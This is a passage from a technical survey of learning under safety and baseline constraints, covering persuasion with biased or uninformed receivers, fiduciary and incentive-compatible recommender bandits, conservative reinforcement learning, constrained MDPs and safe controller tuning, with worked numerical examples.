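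For a Bayesian this is obvious, since a Bayesian can always ignore a signal. It is less obvious for a receiver who acts on a distorted belief. Write β for that belief, so that β = (1 − α) × μ₀ + α × ν. The true posterior is then ν = β/α − ((1 − α)/α) × μ₀. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so the true advantage of the receiver's chosen action over its default action is

(advantage at β)/α − ((1 − α)/α) × (advantage at the prior).

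The advantage at β is at least zero because the receiver chooses the best action for β, and the advantage at the prior is at most zero because the default is the best action there. The whole expression is therefore at least zero after every signal. Intuitively, a receiver who discounts evidence abandons the default only when the evidence is more than strong enough to justify switching. Averaging over the signals gives the theorem.

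The proof fails for a receiver who overreacts. With an α of 1.5, the receiver in the small instance would take action 1 at a posterior of 0.483 and lose 0.58 on average.

Guaranteeing that the receiver does no worse than if the sender stayed silent is also weak protection. Full disclosure gives the receiver in the small instance 0.5 per round. Once the sender knows that α is 0.70, it adds false alarms in one round out of twelve. Each false alarm lowers the receiver's payoff by 3, so its average payoff falls to 0.25 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the sender gains about 833 by moving from full disclosure to the best scheme, and the receiver loses 2,500.

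Learning doesn't always hurt the receiver, though. Pan and colleagues give an example in which state 1 has prior probability 0.1 and the receiver has three actions. The default action gives the receiver 0. The moderate action gives 4 in state 1 and −1 in state 0, and the drastic action gives 54 in state 1 and −51 in state 0. The receiver switches from the default to the moderate action when the probability it assigns to state 1 reaches 0.2, and to the drastic action at 0.5. The sender gets 2 from the moderate action and 10 from the drastic one.

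| True α | Sender believes the receiver is | Posterior after the high signal | Its probability | Receiver's action | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.20 | Default | 0 |
| 0.2 | Biased, with the true α | 0.6 | 0.17 | Moderate | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.20 | Moderate | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | Biased, with the true α | 0.4 | 0.25 | Moderate | 0.25 |

A sender who assumes the receiver is Bayesian chooses a signal meant to induce the drastic action, which a receiver with α = 0.2 or α = 1/3 would never take. With α = 0.2, the signal is too weak to have any effect, so both sides gain if the sender learns α. With α = 1/3, the signal is stronger than needed to induce the moderate action. A sender who knows α weakens the signal in order to send it more often, which makes the receiver worse off.

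### Recommendations that are good for the receiver

Receivers who know the prior can judge the evidence for themselves, but many people follow recommendations without knowing it. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) considers a platform that recommends videos from a new channel. Neither the platform nor its users know how often the channel's videos are good. The platform checks each video before deciding whether to recommend it, and may want users to watch more than is good for them.

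Zu and colleagues require the platform's schemes to be persuasive, meaning that each recommended action is the best one for the user under the true prior. Users who don't know the prior couldn't detect a violation at the time, but they may find out afterwards how good the recommendations were, and the platform has a reputation to protect.

The algorithm estimates the prior from the states seen so far and keeps a set of candidate priors around the estimate. Among the schemes that are persuasive for every candidate, it picks the one with the highest expected payoff for the sender under the estimate. In round t of a game with T rounds, the radius of the set is proportional to √(log T / t), so the set shrinks as the game goes on. With the settings in the proof, the probability that the algorithm ever uses an unpersuasive scheme is at most 1/√T, or 1 percent for 10,000 rounds.

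In the small instance with a Bayesian receiver, this caution lowers the sender's payoff. A sender who knows that the prior is 0.25 recommends action 1 in two-ninths of the cases where the state is 0, and earns 0.417 per round. If the prior could be as low as 0.24, the sender must reduce that share to 0.211 and earns 0.408. If it could be as low as 0.23, the sender earns 0.399. Doubling the uncertainty roughly doubles the loss, from 0.009 to 0.017.

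Zu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the uncertainty in general. If the candidates lie within a distance ε of the true prior, robust persuasion costs the sender at most

4ε / (p₀² × D)

per round, where p₀ is the probability of the least likely state. D measures how much room there is in the receiver's action regions: a ball of radius D must fit inside each of them. (Distances here are sums of absolute differences over the states.) The proof robustifies the best scheme, much as Li and Lin do. The constant can be far too large. In the small instance it is 160, while the true loss is about 0.44 × ε.

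Because ε shrinks like √(log T / t), the total loss is of order √(T log T). The constants matter a great deal at ordinary horizons. With the settings in the proof, a sender in the small instance would lose about 1,180 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,667 for full disclosure in every round. A safety margin of four standard deviations would seldom fail and would reduce the loss to about 280.

### Two limits on robust persuasion

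The bound requires every action region to have some width. In an online appendix, Zu and colleagues give an example in which one region has none. The receiver earns 1 for naming the right one of three states, or 1/3 for declining to guess. The sender wants the receiver to decline, which it does only if it considers all three states exactly equally likely. If the states have probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, a sender who knows this can produce that belief half the time. A sender with any uncertainty about the prior, however small, can't robustly recommend declining, so it earns nothing and its regret is T/2. Pan and colleagues exclude actions of this kind for the same reason.

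The sender must also be allowed to be unpersuasive occasionally. Suppose the receiver wants to match its action to one of two states, and the sender wants action 0 whatever the state. Both states are equally likely, but the sender initially knows only that the probability of state 0 is between 1/4 and 3/4. If it knew the prior, it could recommend action 0 every time and earn 1 per round. A scheme that is persuasive for every prior in the range earns 2/3. No finite run of states can rule out any of these priors with certainty, so a sender that must never be unpersuasive has to keep using that scheme and loses 1/3 per round forever.

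### Does protecting the receiver slow down learning?

Zu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve regret below order √T under the persuasiveness constraint. Li and Lin's sender doesn't know the prior either, but faces no such constraint and has regret of order log T. The constraint may explain the difference, but these two results alone don't establish that.

The lower bound is a reason to doubt this. In its hard case, the sender wants the receiver to take either of two actions, each of which is best for the receiver only in a narrow wedge of beliefs. A sender who knows the prior can split it between the tips of the two wedges and get a payoff of 1 in every round. To allow for an error of ε, the sender has to move both posteriors well away from the tips, which lowers its payoff per round by an amount proportional to ε/(D × p₀). After T rounds, the sender still can't distinguish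 priors that are about 1/√T apart, so the total loss is of order T × 1/√T = √T.

Zu and colleagues show that the bound still holds under a much weaker constraint. Even if the sender can be unpersuasive in a few percent of all rounds, and its losses in those rounds aren't counted, regret in the remaining rounds can still be of order √T.

Li and Lin's algorithm spends on the order of log T rounds searching, and every scheme it uses after that is persuasive. In a long game, it therefore satisfies the relaxed constraint, and its regret is still of order log T.

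In Li and Lin's model, the receivers know the prior, so the sender can learn it from their actions. In the model of Zu and colleagues, the receivers know no more about the prior than the sender does, so the sender can learn it only by counting how often each state occurs, which is much slower.

The constraint also gives the platform a reason to learn the prior. If users followed every recommendation and the platform had no duty to them, it could recommend whatever it liked from the first round.

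### When the receiver has to make several decisions

In a single decision, full disclosure is persuasive under every prior, so a sender can always start with it safely. This is no longer true if some random events happen after the receiver has chosen. Suppose a driver must choose between a motorway with a known travel time and a side road with a level crossing that may close later. A navigation app that doesn't know how often the crossing closes can't be sure which road to recommend.

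*Sequential Information Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) proves that in problems of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee with high probability that its recommendations are persuasive in every round. The paper instead measures the receiver's regret, the total the receiver loses by following the recommendations instead of deviating in the best possible way.

If the app later learns the outcome of every random event, including those on roads the driver didn't take, both the app and the driver can have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If it sees only the events on the chosen route, it has to send drivers down roads they may not like so that it can learn about those roads.

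Suppose the app spends N rounds on this exploration. It can then estimate the probabilities to within about 1/√N, and its later recommendations cost the driver about that much per round. The driver's regret is of order N + T/√N, while the app's is of order N + √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Rounds of exploration | Sender's regret | Receiver's regret | Lower bound on receiver's regret |
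|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |

Each lower bound applies to senders whose own regret is of the order shown in its row. Up to 10,000 rounds of exploration, the app faces a trade-off, because exploring less earns it more but gives its drivers worse advice. Beyond that, most of the harm to drivers comes from exploration itself, because the algorithm does not account for persuasiveness while it explores. Bernasconi and colleagues conjecture that a more careful exploration phase could close the remaining gap.

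### A guaranteed default for every user

The receiver's regret is summed over all rounds, so a low total can still include large losses for a few people. If every round serves a different user, a recommender may need to guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) bases this minimum on what the user would get without the recommender. Its recommender doesn't know an option's payoff until someone has tried it, but one trial is enough because the payoff never changes.

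In their example, option A pays a whole number from 0 to 30, B from 0 to 20 and C from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely. The averages are 15, 10 and 5, so A is what users would choose by themselves. The first user gets A, and suppose it pays 8. The recommender can now try B, which pays 10 on average. It can't simply recommend C, which pays 5 on average, but it can draw lots between the two. If the draw selects B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, the user's expected reward is

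0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8,

exactly what A would have paid.

Economists call this guarantee ex-ante individual rationality because it holds before the draw. After the draw, a user who got C would be better off in expectation with A, given the recommender's information. A stricter guarantee, ex-post individual rationality, requires every option the draw could select to be at least as good as the default in expectation, so the recommender could try B but never C.

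Trying B alone first and leaving C for later would be wasteful, because if B turned out to pay less than 8, the recommender would have nothing left to balance C with. If B pays more than 8, the recommender can use it to balance further trials. For example, if B pays 9, the recommender can give C to each new user with probability (9 − 8)/(9 − 5) = 1/4 until someone has tried it.

The sender in the small instance protected its own baseline similarly, by mixing a probe with a scheme that was sure to work, but its options didn't run out. Here each untested option can serve as a counterweight only until someone tries it, so the order of trials matters. The algorithm of Bahar and colleagues finds the best order by dynamic programming and never needs to mix more than two options at a time. Its total loss against the best possible recommender with the same guarantee stays below a constant, however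 many users arrive.

In the example, if A's reward is 8, later users can expect 11.84 from a recommender with no constraint, 11.77 under the guarantee before the draw and 11.71 under the guarantee after it. These differences are tiny, but Bahar and colleagues construct cases with large ones. With ten options and rewards from 0 to 10, even the weaker guarantee can reduce average welfare by a factor of more than six. But if the alternatives are uniformly distributed and the default is only slightly better at the outset, the factor is at most 8/7.

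Both guarantees are weaker than the duty of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must always do what seems best for the client. Suppose A yields 3, B yields 6, and C yields 5 on average. A fiduciary would give every later user B, but both guarantees allow a trial of C because 5 is still more than the 3 a user would get alone.

### A fixed floor for every user

*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) replaces the default's payoff with a fixed threshold of 0, which a safe option always yields. In every round, the recommender's mixture must have an expected reward of at least 0, given everything the recommender knows. This constraint has no slack and must hold with certainty.

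If a good option has an average reward of g and a bad one an average of −h, the recommender can give the bad option a probability of at most

g / (g + h).

In one example, four options have average rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. A recommender that tries only the two options with positive averages may find that both actually pay less than 0. It then has to give everyone the safe option, even if one of the other two would have paid well. If it instead mixes the best option with the one that averages −1, it can give the −1 option a probability of 2/3 in the first round.

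The good options are thus a budget for testing the bad ones. Even if nothing it tries pays off, a recommender who always mixes a good option with a bad one has an even chance of getting through all four. Surprisingly, this chance doesn't depend on which options it pairs. The choice of pairs affects only which options it is likely to miss, so the recommender should start with the most promising of the bad ones, provided that the bad options have a clear ranking. (In the example, both good options disappoint only about 0.4 percent of the time, so careful planning helps only rarely.)

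Once an option has given a payoff above 0, the recommender can use it to test all the others. If that payoff is 0.5, the recommender can suggest an option with an average payoff of −2 with probability 0.5/2.5, or 1/5, so testing it takes five users on average. The time needed to try every option therefore doesn't grow with T, and the average loss per user approaches 0 as T grows.

As before, the guarantee applies before the draw, and in its basic form it protects only the average. In the first round of the example, two users out of three would get an option on which the recommender expects them to lose 1. Bahar and colleagues suggest that the constraint could also account for variance or risk aversion.

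### Getting users to explore voluntarily

These guarantees assume users follow the recommender's advice. An older line of work studies how a recommender can explore when users follow its advice only if they expect to gain. It began with Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry, and *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) reviews their model. A recommendation is Bayesian incentive-compatible if no other action has a higher expected reward, given that recommendation and what the user knows about the recommender's policy. The user doesn't see earlier users' rewards.

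The recommender exploits that ignorance. Take options A and B from the earlier example, with average rewards of 15 and 10. The first user tries A. The recommender announces that it will recommend B to the second user if A's reward was 20 or less. When the second user hears "B", they can infer only that A's reward is between 0 and 20. A's expected reward is then 10, the same as B's, so the user has no reason to refuse.

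But the recommender knows A's exact payoff. If it was 18, trying B lowers the second user's expected payoff by 8. Later users benefit from the trial only if B's payoff is 19 or 20. Their expected gain is 0.14 each, so it takes 56 of them to make up for the second user's expected loss. Under either of Bahar and colleagues' guarantees, the recommender could try B only if A's payoff had been 10 or less.

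In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar and colleagues argue that users could see such recommendations as a "betrayal of trust". Incentive compatibility protects users relative to what they know, while the fiduciary guarantees protect them relative to what the recommender knows. A recommender can therefore satisfy incentive compatibility and still knowingly make a user worse off.

A recommender can meet both standards. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis hide exploration by dividing users into blocks and picking one user at random in each block to explore. The others get the best known option, so a user who can't tell which group they are in expects to gain overall. Bahar and colleagues use the same method, but their explorers also get the guarantee before the draw. They need the blocks only because users may know their exact place in line. If users know nothing about their place and there are enough of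 them, the original algorithm is incentive-compatible without blocks.

Collecting the first samples can take a very large number of users when there are many related options. *Geometry Meets Incentives (2025)* studies options whose rewards are linear in d features. Earlier methods needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with d. If the options fill a d-dimensional ball, the paper's algorithm needs a number that grows only polynomially with d.

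Most of this work also assumes that users all share the same beliefs and that the recommender knows what those beliefs are. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) drops both assumptions and lets rewards change slowly over time. It assumes that users are slightly unsure of their place in line. A user who knows that roughly 113,000 people came before them, give or take 500, is uncertain enough.

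The method relies on the algorithm having low swap regret, which means that, for each action, the people who were recommended it would not have gained much by all switching to another action. A user who could be any of these people therefore expects to gain little by refusing the recommendation. This argument fails for recommendations that are too rare, so Ramalingam and colleagues assume that users give every action a reasonable chance of being the best.

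Following the advice is then approximately an equilibrium, whatever else users believe about the rewards. But the guarantee holds only on average over the roles a user might have, so a user who learned they were an explorer could still have good reason to refuse.

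## Baseline constraints in reinforcement learning

In the games discussed so far, the learner's action in one round did not change the situation it faced in the next. In reinforcement learning it can, so a risky action may lower the payoff in more than one round.

Suppose a merchant who gets an unconvincing fraud warning ignores all messages for the next 30 rounds. In the small instance, the sender then loses 1/3 in each of those rounds after a failed probe, in addition to the original loss of up to 1. The five failures in the traced game then raise regret from 5.7 to about 56. Full disclosure can't make up the loss right away, because it also earns nothing while the merchant ignores messages. With a slack of 0.1, the sender would have to build up a surplus for about 292 rounds to cover the first failed probe, instead of 22.

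The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. "State" here means the learner's situation, such as whether the merchant is reading messages, not the hidden fact that a sender reveals. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In this setting, the baseline is also a policy.

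Many results assume that the learner plays episodes of fixed length that all begin in the same state. An episode then resembles one pull in a bandit problem, with a policy as the arm. With ten states, three actions and five steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ policies even without randomization. But their values all depend on the same transition probabilities, so data from one policy help the learner evaluate the others.

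### What should the floor apply to?

Garcelon and colleagues were the first to analyze baseline constraints in reinforcement learning. They had to decide which payoff totals to compare, since the learner and the baseline may be in different states after a few rounds. They point out that no algorithm can guarantee actual payoffs, because these depend partly on chance.

A constraint on long-run averages would be too weak. Suppose a machine earns nothing for ten rounds after each change of settings and 2 per round after that, while the baseline earns 1 per round. Every setting has a long-run average of 2 if kept, so a learner who changed the settings every ten rounds would satisfy the constraint but never earn anything.

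Another option is to average the learner's total over all possible runs. The learner can't check this average because it sees only one run. It could simulate itself in an estimated model of the environment, but the error would grow with time.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore take the learner's actual sequence of policies as given and require, for every t,

expected total from π₁, π₂, …, πₜ in that order ≥ (1 − κ) × expected total from the baseline over t rounds.

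The left side carries the state over from one policy to the next, so it includes the after-effects of risky choices. The sequence is random, so the inequality has to hold with high probability. Playing the baseline no longer automatically adds to the budget, because the learner may be in a worse state than the baseline alone would have reached.

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety check to a standard learner called UCRL2. It works in phases:

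1. Find all the decision processes that fit the data so far, and the policy with the highest long-run average in any of them.
2. Make a low estimate of the total payoff from all past policies and from this one. For each policy, multiply the lowest plausible average by the number of rounds, then subtract an allowance for starting in a bad state.
3. If the total stays above the floor, play the new policy for the whole phase. Otherwise, play the baseline.

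The length of a UCRL2 phase isn't known in advance, so CUCRL2 lets each phase run at most one round longer than the previous one. It also uses data from baseline phases to improve its model.

Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated shop with room for six items. Each month the manager decides how many to order before seeing the demand, and pays for ordering and storage. The baseline tops the stock up to four items and earns 0.565 per month on average, while the best policy earns 0.603. A manager who always followed the baseline would earn about 2,660 less than the best policy over the 70,000 months of a run.

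In 100 runs, CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint at every slack tested. UCRL2 often violated it in the first 15,000 months, especially when the slack was small. CUCRL2's regret first grew as fast as the baseline's. The algorithm then began to alternate between the baseline and new policies, and eventually behaved like UCRL2. This transition took longer when the slack was smaller.

In the shop example, the starting stock changes the total payoff under the baseline by at most 0.651, a little more than the average monthly payoff. A bad order therefore does little lasting harm once the manager returns to the baseline, which makes the shop an easy test.

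In theory, too, CUCRL2 matches UCRL2's regret of order √T. But the bound on the number of rounds spent on the baseline also grows like √T, whereas in bandit problems it is at most logarithmic. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which excludes traps such as the ledge that broke the robot. The bound also grows with the longest time any policy could take to get from one state to another. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a conservative learner can avoid this dependence.

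Fixed episodes make the problem much easier because the damage from a bad policy ends with the episode. The number of episodes that use the baseline policy then grows only like log T.

### When the extra cost stops growing

The budget calculation of Yang and colleagues also shows how much a constraint must cost in episodic problems. Suppose that any unconstrained learner can have regret of at least C × √n over n episodes. If the baseline earns b and the best policy earns g more, the shortfall that the budget must cover is the largest value of C × √n − (κb + g) × n, which is C²/(4 × (κb + g)). Saving that much with baseline episodes adds regret of order

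C² × g / (κb × (κb + g)).

The length of the game doesn't appear in this expression. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, C² is of order H³SA, or 3,750 for ten states, three actions and five steps. Suppose the baseline earns 2.5 per episode and the best policy 3. Ignoring unstated constants and logarithms, the calculation gives:

| Slack κ | Largest shortfall | Baseline episodes needed | Added regret |
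|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 1,786 | 71,400 | 35,700 |

Reducing the slack barely changes the shortfall but makes saving much slower. The extra loss is independent of the game's length only if the game is long enough for the learner to finish saving. In a game of 5,000 episodes, a learner with a slack of 0.1 that saved first would never explore. With no slack, it could never start exploring, like the sender that protects full disclosure in the small instance.

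Yang and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can match this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, even without being given g. Their result reduces the added term in Garcelon and colleagues' episodic bound by a factor of S × H², which is 250 in the example.

A minimum on the total reward so far still allows a disastrous episode. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that could damage itself in a single episode while learning to walk. Their algorithm, StepMix, constructs a series of policies between the baseline and the most promising new policy. If the new policy's reward in an episode might fall below the minimum, StepMix uses a mixture of policies that stays above the minimum even on a low estimate of its reward.

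StepMix's constraint adds regret of order C² × g/(κb)². Li and colleagues describe this as a small constant factor above the lower bound for the cumulative constraint. The factor is 1 + g/(κb), which is 3 in the example with a slack of 0.1 but 21 with a slack of 0.01. Since the lower bound comes from the weaker constraint, the two bounds don't show whether protecting every episode requires that much more regret.

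StepMix can also work without an explicit baseline policy. With enough data generated by an unknown safe policy, the learner can extract an approximately safe baseline and obtain similar guarantees.

### A separate limit on cost

A self-driving car could reach its destination sooner by crossing the middle of the road, which would give it a high payoff but be unsafe. A constrained Markov decision process therefore gives each action a cost as well as a reward, and limits the expected total cost of an episode. A floor on payoff in each episode is the special case in which the cost is lost reward.

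*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the learner knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. The learner plays this policy until its estimates are precise enough. It then uses high estimates of both rewards and costs, and chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. The optimism about rewards encourages exploration, which the pessimism about costs keeps safe.

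With high probability, this algorithm stays within the limit on expected cost in every episode. The main term of its regret bound is of order √T and inversely proportional to the margin. When the margin is below 1, halving it also quadruples a smaller term.

If the learner doesn't know a safe policy but knows that one with a certain margin exists, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a constant. This guarantee is much weaker because it covers only the summed costs, so ten episodes that are 0.1 below the limit can cancel one that is 1 above it. The constant can also be very large. In the example with ten states, a margin of 0.5 gives a bound of at least 37 million, ignoring logarithms and unstated constants. No learner could exceed the limit by more than 5 per episode, so any learner would satisfy this bound in a game of fewer than 7.5 million episodes.

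A small margin slows learning because it limits how often the learner can try something new. Write d for the margin of the known safe policy, and suppose that a new policy might exceed the limit by e. As when a recommender balances a bad option with a good one, the new policy's probability can be at most

d / (d + e).

For e = 0.4, this is 20 percent with a margin of 0.1 and only 2.4 percent with a margin of 0.01.

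The learner can escape this restriction if it finds a safe policy with a larger margin. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the known margin d from d*, the largest margin any policy could have. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for safety rather than reward. It makes a high estimate of d* and finds the policy that seems to achieve it. It then makes a low estimate of that policy's actual margin and uses the policy as often as the rule above permits.

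The search ends once the low estimate is at least half the high one. The learner then has a safe policy with a margin of at least d*/2 and uses it as the new default. With high probability, expected costs stay within the limit in every episode, including those of the search. Regret is of order

√T/d* + 1/(d × d*),

where the second term is the cost of the search. For a million episodes and d* = 0.1, ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem, the bounds compare as follows:

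| Known margin d | Regret bound with the original default | Regret bound with MA-OPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

A poor default therefore makes the start expensive but no longer slows learning for the whole game.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. To show that the loss from searching is unavoidable, they consider two attractive actions, only one of which has a large margin, and a learner that doesn't know which. A policy that is safe in both cases can give the two actions a combined probability of only about d/d*. Each trial provides information in proportion to d*², so each episode provides it in proportion to d × d*. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/(d × d*) episodes to tell the cases apart, and it loses a constant amount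 in each episode.

The sender in the small instance also gains a margin as it learns. With no slack, full disclosure gives the sender no margin, but the interval-safe scheme gives it one as soon as one probe succeeds.

MA-OPS allows the objective to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the distribution of costs must stay the same. If a safe action became dangerous, the learner could still judge it safe based on old data.

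Two papers from 2026 address other questions about the same model. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* proves that about H³SA/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy that is within ε of the best and exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 375,000 episodes in the example, again ignoring logarithms and constants. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* analyses learners that start from a safe policy, and separates the regret caused by relying on that policy from the regret of ordinary learning.

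### Persuasion when actions have consequences

A Markov persuasion process adds persuasion to these models. At each step, the sender privately observes an outcome, such as the quality of a film, and recommends an action to a new receiver. The receiver's action and the outcome determine both payoffs and help determine the next state. Each receiver cares only about their own step, but the sender has to plan ahead and might accept a lower payoff now to reach a state in which later receivers are easier to persuade.

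Here the receivers' actions help determine the sequence of games, whereas the sender takes that sequence as given in the extension where Pan and colleagues let the prior and payoffs vary.

Jibang Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the model in *Sequential Information Design: Markov Persuasion Process and Its Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. The sender knows the receivers' payoffs but has to learn its own payoffs, the priors and the transition probabilities. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the sender's payoffs, so that it explores, and pessimistic estimates of the priors, so that following its recommendations stays in the receivers' interest. With high probability, every recommendation is persuasive, and regret is of order √T.

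In *Markov Persuasion Processes*, Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024) object that a streaming platform doesn't know its users' preferences so precisely. They add that Jibang Wu and colleagues' bound can become exponentially large when some action is best for receivers only under a small set of schemes. In their own model, neither the sender nor the receivers know anything about payoffs, priors or transitions at the start.

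No sender in this position can be persuasive in every episode and have regret that grows more slowly than T. Suppose the sender earns a payoff only if the receiver takes action 1, which is better for the receiver than action 2 in one possible world and worse in the other. Recommending action 1 harms the receiver in the second world, and avoiding it lowers the sender's payoff in the first. Revealing the outcome wouldn't protect the receiver either, because the receiver doesn't know the payoff from each action.

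Bacchiocchi and colleagues measure the total violation of persuasiveness, which is the amount receivers lose by following recommendations instead of taking their best actions. If the sender later learns the payoffs of all available actions, both regret and violation can be of order √T. If it learns only the payoffs of the actions receivers took, it has to explore. With exploration of order N, where N is at least √T, regret is of order N and violation is of order T/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors and dependence on the problem's size.

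The navigation app example involved nearly the same trade-off, but its algorithm explored without regard to whether its schemes were persuasive. The algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues explores only with schemes that could still be persuasive given the data so far. With 100,000 rounds of exploration out of a million, this reduces the violation from 100,000 to about 3,200, which matches the lower bound.

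The algorithm assumes that receivers always follow recommendations. Bacchiocchi and colleagues justify this by noting that the average violation per episode approaches zero. But the first receivers each appear only once, so they gain nothing from better recommendations later. The sender has no guaranteed payoff either, since the theory allows it to lose a constant amount in every exploratory episode.

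### Expanding a set of safe choices

Some methods start with a few choices known to be safe and certify others nearby, instead of using a budget or mixing in a safe policy. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for settings such as the parameters of a robot's controller. It assumes that performance changes smoothly with the setting and models this relationship with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every setting.

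Suppose the performance floor is 1, and the lower bound on performance at a setting of 0.5 is 1.6. If performance can change by at most 2 per unit of the setting, every setting within 0.3 of 0.5 must also meet the floor, so the learner can try anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If the lower bound at 0.8 turns out to be 1.2, the safe range extends to 0.9. SafeOpt chooses experiments that might reveal a better setting or enlarge the safe range.

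The certificate depends on the assumed smoothness. If performance could change by 4 per unit, a setting of 0.8 might perform at 0.4, far below the floor. The learner can't easily check the assumption without trying the settings it is supposed to avoid. Expansion can also leave the learner stuck on one side of an unsafe region, even if the best setting is on the other. A learner with a cumulative budget could risk jumping across.

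SafeOpt would not work for the sender in the small instance because the sender's payoff drops to zero just above the true α. No limit on the payoff's rate of change holds across this drop, so a successful probe never guarantees that the next one is safe.

SafeMDP applies the same idea to states. The learner visits a new state only if the state looks safe and the learner can reach it and return through states already certified as safe. This rule would have kept the robot from driving off the ledge.

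### From simulations to machines

Baseline constraints are much more developed in theory than in practice. Garcelon and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated problems, and Li and colleagues used synthetic ones. Most tests on physical machines concern limits on dangerous states or poor controller settings, rather than a minimum on cumulative reward.

Controller tuning suits such methods because a controller often has only a few parameters and engineers can measure its performance directly. Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites their work alongside applications to car control. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also covers room-temperature controllers. According to *A Decade of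 Learning-Based Control* (2026), researchers are still working on safety during tuning, controllers with many parameters, and systems that change after tuning.

Two methods from 2026 were tested in simulation and then on hardware. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them on a real robot. Requiring a policy to be safe under every plausible model of the robot's movements would take too much computation, so the learner draws a finite sample of models and requires the policy to be safe under all of them. The paper proves that, under certain regularity conditions, this keeps the robot safe throughout learning with high probability.

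A common safety method overrides the learner abruptly when an action looks dangerous, which disrupts both the movement and the learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026) describe AutoSafe, a system that shifts gradually towards protective actions as the risk rises. They tested it on a physical cart-pole, a cart that has to balance a pole by moving back and forth. This is a useful test of whether the method works outside a simulator, but a cart-pole's failures do far less damage than those of a car or an aircraft.

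Low regret early in learning can be misleading. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (November 2026) studies a learner that chooses among controllers for a quadrotor or a building while keeping a cost within a budget. Two competing methods had lower regret than the paper's new method at first because they exceeded the budget, which is the only way to beat the best safe policy. By the end of the quadrotor test, their regret had reached 94 and 88, compared with 57 for the new method. Their policies also exceeded the budget about four times as often as the new method's on the quadrotor and nine times as often on the building. The new method's total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but it isn't zero.

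A transit operator that can't risk experimenting on passengers may prefer to learn from existing records. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) does this for flex-route transit, in which buses can leave their usual route to serve passengers nearby. It uses real operations data to calculate a high-confidence lower bound on a new policy's performance, and searches for the policy with the highest bound. The operator can then deploy that policy if its bound is above the current policy's performance.

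This avoids exploration altogether, but Garcelon and colleagues note that the old policy must have explored enough for the learner to judge alternatives. A marketplace that had always disclosed fully would have no data on other disclosure policies, however many years its records covered.
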